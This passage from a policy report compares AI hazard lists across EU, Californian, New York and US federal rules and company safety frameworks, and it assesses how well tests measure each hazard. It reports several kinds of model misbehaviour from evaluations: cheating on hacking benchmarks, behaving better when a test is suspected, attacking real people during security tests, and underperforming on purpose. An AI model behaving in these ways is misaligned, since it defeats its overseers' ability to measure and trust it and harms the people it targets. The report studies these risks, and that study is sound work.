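| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate risk | No longer a separate risk | A possible source of loss of control |
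| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | On a list for possible consideration | Among the matters to consider when looking for further risks |

Here, unlike in the American order, a hazard that developers would have had to assess was removed from the compulsory list. Discrimination is the clearest example. Automated AI research lost its separate entry but remained part of the analysis of another risk.

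Companies complained loudly about the drafts, but mostly about the duties they would impose. In February 2025 Google objected to the provisions on outside testing and copyright, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to oppose the code. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. Industry groups repeatedly argued that the code required more than the act did. That argument could apply to the list of risks as well as to testing, so companies may have helped to shorten the list even though removing discrimination from it was not one of their main demands.

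Civil society groups asked the drafters to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights compulsory again, and Reporters Without Borders left the process over the code's treatment of threats to reliable news. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act wrote to the Commission to object that a code of practice should not narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

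The act's text gives some support to both the critics and the drafters. Its preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as an example of a systemic risk, but it defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model can discriminate against job applicants as effectively as a strong one, but it probably can't help design a pathogen. The drafters might have moved discrimination for that reason even without lobbying.

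Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl documented unequal access to the drafting process. Model developers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for other people's questions. Everyone could also comment in writing. The two organisations concluded that the unequal access helped large technology companies weaken the code.

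Their evidence shows that the companies had an opportunity to influence the text. Linking them to the change on discrimination would require workshop minutes or written comments asking for that change, followed by the drafters' response. The workshops also had a legitimate purpose, since only developers could explain how they tested their models. And the companies did not get everything they wanted. Assessing the risk of manipulation stayed compulsory, though manipulation is hard to measure, and the final code kept a qualified requirement for outside evaluation.

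### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. The table compares them with the two versions of New York's RAISE Act.

| Text | Hazards | Central duty | Companies with the main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable harms | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Those training models that cost over $100 million | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
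| SB 53, signed 2025 | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Publish a framework and summaries of assessments | Over $500 million in revenue | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | CBRN weapons; serious crimes by an unsupervised model | No release at unreasonable risk | Over $100 million spent on training computation | $10 million, then $30 million |
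| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's SB 53 imposed lighter duties than the earlier SB 1047, and it both expanded and cut the list of hazards. It added loss of control, dropped the open-ended category of comparable harms, and raised the threshold for property damage from $500 million to $1 billion. It also narrowed the cyber clause, which in SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

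The best-known company letters on SB 1047 focused on matters other than the hazards it covered. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had happened. In August they removed the agency, narrowed that power, deleted criminal penalties for false statements and required reasonable care instead of "reasonable assurance", but kept the four categories of hazard. Wiener acknowledged Anthropic's influence, so these amendments are among the few changes that both sides attribute to a particular request.

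OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set rules on national security risks and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, while Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto followed heavy lobbying, but he did not base it on a claim that the bill named the wrong hazards.

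SB 53 moved from duties of care to publication requirements for at least two possible reasons. Companies preferred publication, and in June 2025 a working group of experts that Newsom had convened recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the expert advice and the industry's case were not wholly separate. Late in the session, legislators also dropped a plan to require annual outside audits starting in 2030.

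Neither the companies' main letters nor the experts' recommendations explain the narrower cyber clause. The drafters may have wanted to merge two overlapping categories, or someone may have asked for the change in a private meeting. California's lobbying reports wouldn't settle this, because they list the bills a client lobbied on and what it paid, but not the clauses it wanted changed.

### The RAISE Act under pressure

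New York is a clearer test because the legislature passed one version of its bill in June 2025 and the governor negotiated another while opponents were spending money. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and several universities, called the bill unworkable and advertised against it. *The Verge* estimated from Meta's public advertising records that this campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000.

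Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target, chosen in November, was Alex Bores, the act's State Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into a separate fund for California politics. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, but not until February 2026, too late to affect the terms Governor Hochul had agreed with legislators in December.

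The amendments weakened the RAISE Act's duties and penalties but somewhat widened its definition of hazards, so if opponents lobbied for a shorter list of hazards, they did not get it.

More likely, the list came with the rest of the text that New York copied from California. Companies wanted one set of rules, and on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul approved the bill, Trump signed an order aimed at curbing state AI laws. Hochul may have been responding to the companies, Trump, California's example or some combination of these, and the dates are consistent with each possibility.

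Companies have also asked for state laws. Semafor reported that by May 2026 OpenAI was promoting them with the White House's approval, despite Trump's order. A company that helps write a modest law in one state may gain more from other states copying it than from defeating each bill in turn.

### The industry's reasons and the replies

One common objection is that catastrophic risks from AI are speculative. Andreessen Horowitz and other critics of SB 1047 argued that legislators were regulating imagined disasters and would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. Supporters replied that a state shouldn't wait for mass casualties. In 2025, the California working group found that evidence for some of these risks had grown since the bill was vetoed. Mythos has since weakened the objection for cyberattacks in particular.

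This argument may have helped to weaken duties, but it does not predict which hazards stayed on the lists. Loss of control was the most speculative item in 2025, so it should have been among the first to go, but both states added it. The EU drafters demoted discrimination, although there was ample evidence of it from ordinary software.

Companies also object to duplicated rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Critics answered that a voluntary federal agreement is no substitute for a legal duty, since either side can withdraw from it. In a limited concession, SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Avoiding duplication tends to make hazard lists more alike, which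 can lengthen a list, as it did in New York, or shorten it.

The argument about China had the most visible effect in Washington, where it contributed to the cancellation in May. It applies much more to the length of a review than to the hazards covered. A 90-day wait is a real disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months, but covering more hazards need not lengthen the wait, since different teams can test a model for hacking and for biological risk during the same 30 days. Ferren also describes officials as divided over what competition with China requires. Some want to free companies from rules, some want to direct AI towards military uses, and others want to limit its worst risks first.

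### Why a change after lobbying may have another cause

A change that follows a company's request doesn't prove that the company caused it, because officials may have intended the change already. Drafters often publish a broad first version to find out which parts cause trouble, so later drafts tend to shrink even when nobody has much influence. The EU experts, for example, presented their first draft as a basis for discussion.

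Requests also come from several sides. The 30-day window in Order 14409 followed calls from Sacks and from companies, but also an internal campaign by Wiles and Bessent to rescue the order. They may have accepted a shorter window to get it signed. In that case, both the lobbying and the officials' determination to have some kind of review mattered, and there might have been no review window without the alarm over Mythos.

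The people who describe these negotiations are rarely neutral. Allies of Sacks have reason to exaggerate what he won, as campaign groups do with what the industry took away. Most accounts of the May calls rely on unnamed sources, and even the list of callers is uncertain, given Musk's denial.

Lobbying can succeed even where the text stays the same, because a draft may already contain the concessions its drafters expect to need. The clause against licensing is a plausible example, since it was in place before the calls that stopped the May draft. Notes from the early May briefings, or drafts older than the leaked one, would show this kind of influence if the government released them. They would also show whether anyone had listed biological weapons before the drafters settled on hacking.

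## How good the tests are for each hazard

Officials may have built Order 14409 around hacking because it was the hazard they could measure best. That explanation depends on how good the tests for the other hazards are. To support a decision about releasing a model, a test must measure something close to the real harm, still separate stronger models from weaker ones, and have a score at which someone would act. Few AI tests meet all three conditions.

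### Cyberattack

Most hacking tests use the format of competitions for human hackers. The model attacks a vulnerable system and must find a hidden string of characters called a flag. A program can check the flag instantly, and two laboratories marking the same answer will agree. Cybench, a public benchmark, contains 40 such tasks from past competitions. In CVE-Bench, another benchmark, the model attacks software through a known flaw, and the test checks for a particular effect, such as a server that stops responding.

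In late 2025 CAISI searched the records of its own tests for cases where models had reached the right result in an unintended way. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a Cybench task three times by finding the flag or a published solution online, and the older o3 did so once. On CVE-Bench, several models caused the required effect without using the intended flaw. One task required GPT-4o to send a request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but the model flooded the server with random data until it went down.

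These shortcuts distort the scores in different ways. A model that copies a published answer hasn't shown how it would do against a new target. Flooding a server is a crude but real attack, so GPT-4o's score overstated its skill with software flaws but correctly recorded that it could knock the server offline. CAISI found that successful shortcuts were fairly rare on most of its benchmarks and that failed attempts were much more common.

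Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem. Every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing any result, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. Asking the models can't replace this work, because they described their own cheating as wrong in less than half of cases.

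Hacking benchmarks also quickly become too easy for AI. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells security testing, so it has a reason to criticize free alternatives, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index made a similar complaint about AI tests in general.

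Officials could still use a saturated benchmark to clear weak models, because a model that fails easy tasks is unlikely to be dangerous at hacking. But if the threshold in Order 14409 were based on a test that every new model passed, the NSA would have to designate all of them, and the score wouldn't show which ones most needed 30 days of attention.

Newer tests therefore use simulated networks and longer attacks. In June 2026 Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark that checks whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain extra privileges and reach a restricted part of a network. This is much closer to a real break-in than finding a flag, but a real target may have staff who notice the attack and respond. Slater thinks testers are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

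Making the tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in one hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real people and systems. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around 1 October, after staff had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran.

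Even so, hacking tests are good enough to support a release decision, as long as someone keeps replacing the tasks and checking how the models solved them.

### Biological weapons

The cheapest biology tests are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical problems in virus research, and leading models have outscored human experts on such benchmarks. But experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

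Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who previously worked in biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers on this problem. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) focuses on the gap between the measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is large because someone with a correct answer would still have to turn it into a working procedure, carry that out by hand, obtain the materials, produce enough of the pathogen and spread it. A question set covers getting the correct answer and perhaps part of turning it into a procedure.

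Turner also tried to use AI agents to check the review's facts, and nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject. Refusals can hide a model's knowledge, so serious tests of ability use versions with the safeguards turned off.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

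The participants worked over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

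Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that AI made no difference. The success rate with AI (5.2%) was 0.79 times the rate without it (6.6%), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is roughly the range of true effects that the data can't easily rule out. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the interval corresponds to between 1.6% and 17% succeeding with it. The models could have seriously hindered novices or more than doubled their successes, and a government deciding whether to allow a release would badly want to know which.

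The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had. This trial already took more than 22,000 hours of participants' paid time.

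Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

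The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

#### Why the result has aged

The trial doesn't measure what the models of late 2026 can do, because participants used older ones: Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the final session. The following month, METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, released a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Better models and specialised tools can also reduce mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and users have had more practice since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case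 estimate.

However, some of the trial's simplifications made it easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one continuous project.

Developers' more recent tests are quicker, but their results are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which Anthropic had teams of experts work with Claude Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings are also based on estimates of what people could have done without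 the model, whereas Hong and colleagues had a comparison group.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI has a similar gap, acknowledging that it had not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift on one test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes this test as a simulation in which the model had to plan and run weeks of genetic work on harmless organisms without human guidance.

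Biology tests are too imprecise to show that a strong model is safe, but they can justify extra precautions when they fail to rule out danger, as they did for several developers in 2025.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is much less public testing for these weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 models in fields that include chemistry, and Signature Science does both chemical and biological work for CAISI. The WMDP Benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024 as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, shows the imbalance. Of its 3,668 public multiple-choice questions, 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and none on nuclear or radiological weapons.

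Chemistry questions have the same weakness as virology questions. They test what a model knows, but not whether a person could use the answer to make a nerve agent without being poisoned by it. No publicly known trial for chemical weapons is as large as the one by Hong and colleagues.

The NNSA may have very good tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge, but they are secret, so outsiders can't judge them. Radiological weapons depend less on secret knowledge. An attacker's main difficulty is probably getting the radioactive material, and reviewers would learn little about that by testing a model's knowledge.

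### Loss of control

Hacking and biology tests mainly measure what a model can do, but a loss-of-control test also has to measure what a model will do when nobody is checking. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently after release.

In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

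An invented example shows how much this could weaken a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real jobs but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of test runs and never in real use. It would misbehave in only 0.2% of test runs, so testers who did 300 runs would have a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may also suspect a test during ordinary work.

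There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers reduced models' awareness of being in a test, and fell when they increased that awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the pattern is general, a test that models recognise as a test could understate some kinds of misbehaviour by a factor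 of about five.

Testers can't measure test awareness just by counting how often a model mentions it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs of unspoken awareness. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that test awareness had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

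A model may also behave worse if it thinks that nothing in the test is real, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. During AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

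A bad result in a loss-of-control test can therefore justify delaying a release, but good results can't justify going ahead with one.

Where tests are lacking, developers rely on arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of this hazard on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

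In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because the judgment depends on limited abilities, it has to be made again for every stronger model. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

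### Harmful manipulation

Researchers can test persuasion on real people without much danger, so the evidence is better than expected for such a vague hazard. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and colleagues, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

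When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, the model moved opinions by about 16 points on average. A month later, more than a third of the effect of AI conversations remained. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring the argument to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

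Testing a model as released could therefore miss much of what a political campaign could do with it. This matters most for open-weight models, which a campaign could itself train for persuasion.

The experiment only partly tests whether a model could be used to steal an election. Its participants were paid to take part, whereas real voters can leave at any time and will also hear opposing arguments. Changing someone's opinion on one issue may not change their vote. There is also no agreed score at which persuasion becomes harmful, since doctors and charities try to change people's minds too. Measuring false claims alongside the change in opinion would help distinguish manipulation from honest argument. A developer could probably run a smaller version of the experiment on each new model within days, unlike an eight-week laboratory trial.

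### Test quality and legal coverage

The table ranks the hazards by how well public tests could support a release decision. "State laws" means California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act.

| Rank | Hazard | Public tests | Main weakness | Order 14409 | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattack | Tasks with checkable success; simulated networks | Older tests wear out quickly | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes, if large-scale |
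| 2 | Harmful manipulation | Large randomised experiments | No agreed level of harm | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Biological weapons | Question sets; one large laboratory trial; expert exercises | Human trials are slow and imprecise | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Chemical weapons | Question sets; expert probing | No large human trial | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Loss of control | Observed behaviour in staged tasks | A clean result may reflect test awareness | No | Yes | Yes |
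| Unranked | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Almost none | The best tests are secret | No | Yes | Yes |

Manipulation ranks above biology here because its experiments are faster and much more precise, but the order is debatable. Someone who cared most about how close a test's result is to the catastrophe itself could reasonably reverse it, since producing a virus in a laboratory is closer to a pandemic than a shift in opinion is to a stolen election.

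Order 14409 fits the ranking, because it covers only the hazard with the best tests. The state laws don't fit it, because they name loss of control, which has the weakest public tests of the ranked hazards, and leave out manipulation, which has some of the strongest. They also name nuclear weapons, for which a company without security clearances can hardly run a meaningful test. The EU code covers every hazard in the table, regardless of how good the tests are.

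The difference probably comes from how each text uses tests. Order 14409 selects models by their score on a benchmark, so it would be hard to include a hazard without a usable score. Under the state laws, developers write an assessment, and they can write one about loss of control using arguments like Anthropic's. Test quality should therefore limit coverage most where a rule depends on a score. But the drafters of the order could still have covered biology by adding a virology benchmark to the hacking one and treating a high score as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of danger.

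### Whether tests lead to coverage or follow it

Officials have often named a hazard before a good test for it existed. Order 14110 listed CBRN weapons, hacking and evasion of human control in October 2023. Cybench followed in 2024, the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 and the trial by Hong and colleagues in 2026. Order 14409 followed the same sequence, but faster. Trump signed it in June 2026, and agencies had until 1 August to set up the classified benchmarking process.

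Hacking is partly an exception. Hacking competitions had produced tasks with checkable answers for years before anyone tried them on AI models, so officials could be confident that a benchmark was possible. By 2026 the older public tests were too easy for the strongest models, but replacing them was more familiar work than inventing a test for loss of control.

Money also seems to matter. Britain's AISI has roughly eight times CAISI's budget and has studied both persuasion and loss of control, which were in its remit from the start. CAISI has no clear public duty to test American models for either. This compares only two institutes, though, and AISI may have studied these subjects because it attracted researchers who already wanted to work on them.

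Some important tests were done without government backing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder, paid for the laboratory trial. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot began about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law may have encouraged the companies to take part, but it didn't require an outside assessment, and two of the four already had their own reasons to worry about loss of control.

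If coverage usually brings funding for tests, a hazard that nobody covers may stay hard to measure, and officials can then cite the lack of a test as a reason to leave it out. A good test isn't enough to break this cycle, as the case of manipulation shows. Hackenburg and colleagues published their results on manipulation in 2025, but neither Order 14409 nor the amended RAISE Act added the hazard in 2026. The EU's drafters had already put it on their compulsory list in November 2024.

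## What developers' own safety frameworks cover

In 2025, two of the largest AI developers made opposite choices about covering manipulation in their safety frameworks. In April, OpenAI stopped tracking how persuasive its models were, and in September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of hazards. Boundaries between agencies can't explain either choice, because developers decide for themselves which hazards their frameworks cover.

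### A study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies, ranging from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the Korean internet company Naver. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, included every company that had kept a promise made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but published nothing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made it. The study therefore covers the more forthcoming companies in the industry.

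The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked every score. The scores were based only on the text of the frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practices it described elsewhere and lost no points for breaking its commitments.

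Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The totals are a poor guide to which hazards the companies cover. Anthropic leads mainly because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%, while OpenAI scored higher on identifying risks.

Nine of the twelve companies each monitored two to four hazard domains. OpenAI scored highest for covering known risks, with 63%. Google DeepMind came second with 43%, even though it was the only company to cover all four domains the graders suggested: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI left out manipulation but stood out for dividing autonomy into more specific dangers, such as a model that copies itself or deliberately underperforms in tests. The graders evidently rewarded detail as well as breadth. They also gave OpenAI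 credit for dangers it was only researching and did not measure before every release.

Such grades depend heavily on which hazards the graders list. If Stelling and colleagues had expected companies to assess large-scale discrimination, as the first draft of the EU code did, DeepMind's coverage would no longer have looked complete. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria resemble provisions of the EU code, so a company that wrote its framework to satisfy the code would probably score well in the study too.

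Companies rarely explained what they left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati AI company, scored above 10% for justifying their exclusions, and a score of 10% means that a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The scores depend partly on the graders' list of hazards, because graders could only fault a company for not explaining an omission if they had expected the hazard to be covered. But most of the unexplained omissions concern manipulation and particular kinds of loss of control, which are not obscure. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to find hazards that nobody has named yet.

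### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusual in giving general rules for deciding which hazards to track. An ability of a model must create a risk that meets five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
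- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring these tests. Three "tracked categories" passed them in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures models' abilities in these categories before each release that the framework covers. A second tier, "research categories", covers abilities that don't pass all five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study these further and develop ways of measuring them.

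#### Persuasion

OpenAI's earlier framework rated models on persuasion, and its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version dropped the category. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't specify which of the five criteria they failed.

Persuasion most likely fails the test of severity. A campaign that swings an election doesn't directly kill thousands of people, and it could lead to a war only through a long chain of causes. Persuasion does somewhat better on the other tests. The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion quite precisely, though such changes may not closely track a catastrophe. Propaganda was common long before 2021, but no government could afford to hold a separate, tailored conversation with every voter.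 The harm can also be hard to undo, because even if opponents answer a false claim, a country can't easily rerun an election.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and quotes the company's earlier definition of "Critical" persuasion, the level at which a model could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. Such a model would surely pass the severity test, so persuasion fails that test only if OpenAI judges it by what models can do now or soon. OpenAI judged self-improvement more generously, by what might happen if models began to accelerate AI research beyond human oversight.

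The timing also invites suspicion, because the old framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that it still rated above "medium" after adding safeguards, and its models were one step away from such a rating. On the other hand, the new version abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings for every hazard, so persuasion wasn't singled out in that respect. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and still investigates influence operations, but it stopped routinely measuring persuasion before release and did not even make persuasion a research category.

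#### Nuclear weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons down to a research category, even though they easily pass the tests for severity and immediacy. It wrote that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context", so the hazard fails the test for measurability. It also mentioned physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material, which make it less plausible that a model's advice would be decisive.

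OpenAI gave secrecy as a reason for taking a hazard off its public list, which is the most direct evidence that secrecy can have this effect. But secrecy didn't prevent OpenAI from doing more, as Anthropic's work with the NNSA shows. OpenAI planned to consult the government and strengthen its safeguards if a model developed the relevant ability.

A company that requires hazards to be measurable can leave neglected ones off its list, just as governments can. OpenAI's research categories are a sensible response, but they help only the hazards OpenAI puts in them.

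### Google DeepMind and Cohere

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework added a hazard: models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition came from its own research on manipulation. OpenAI had dropped the hazard five months earlier, arguing that many problems of persuasion needed society-wide solutions. The two companies had similar models and could read the same studies, so the quality of the available tests doesn't explain why they made opposite decisions.

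Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks, along with autonomy and self-replication. Its reason, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, was that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how harm would come about. OpenAI had similar doubts about measuring nuclear risk but kept the subject under study. Weak studies leave a danger uncertain, which is at least as much a reason to research it further as to drop it. Unlike most companies, Cohere recorded its reasoning, but it scored no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions, apparently because the graders wanted a fuller argument.

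### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish two frameworks, one voluntary and one to comply with the law. Anthropic's voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been through five versions since February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking.

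In the table, "yes" means the company sets a threshold for the hazard or names it as a risk to assess. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.

| Framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
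| Anthropic, voluntary (July 2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, legal (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Not listed |
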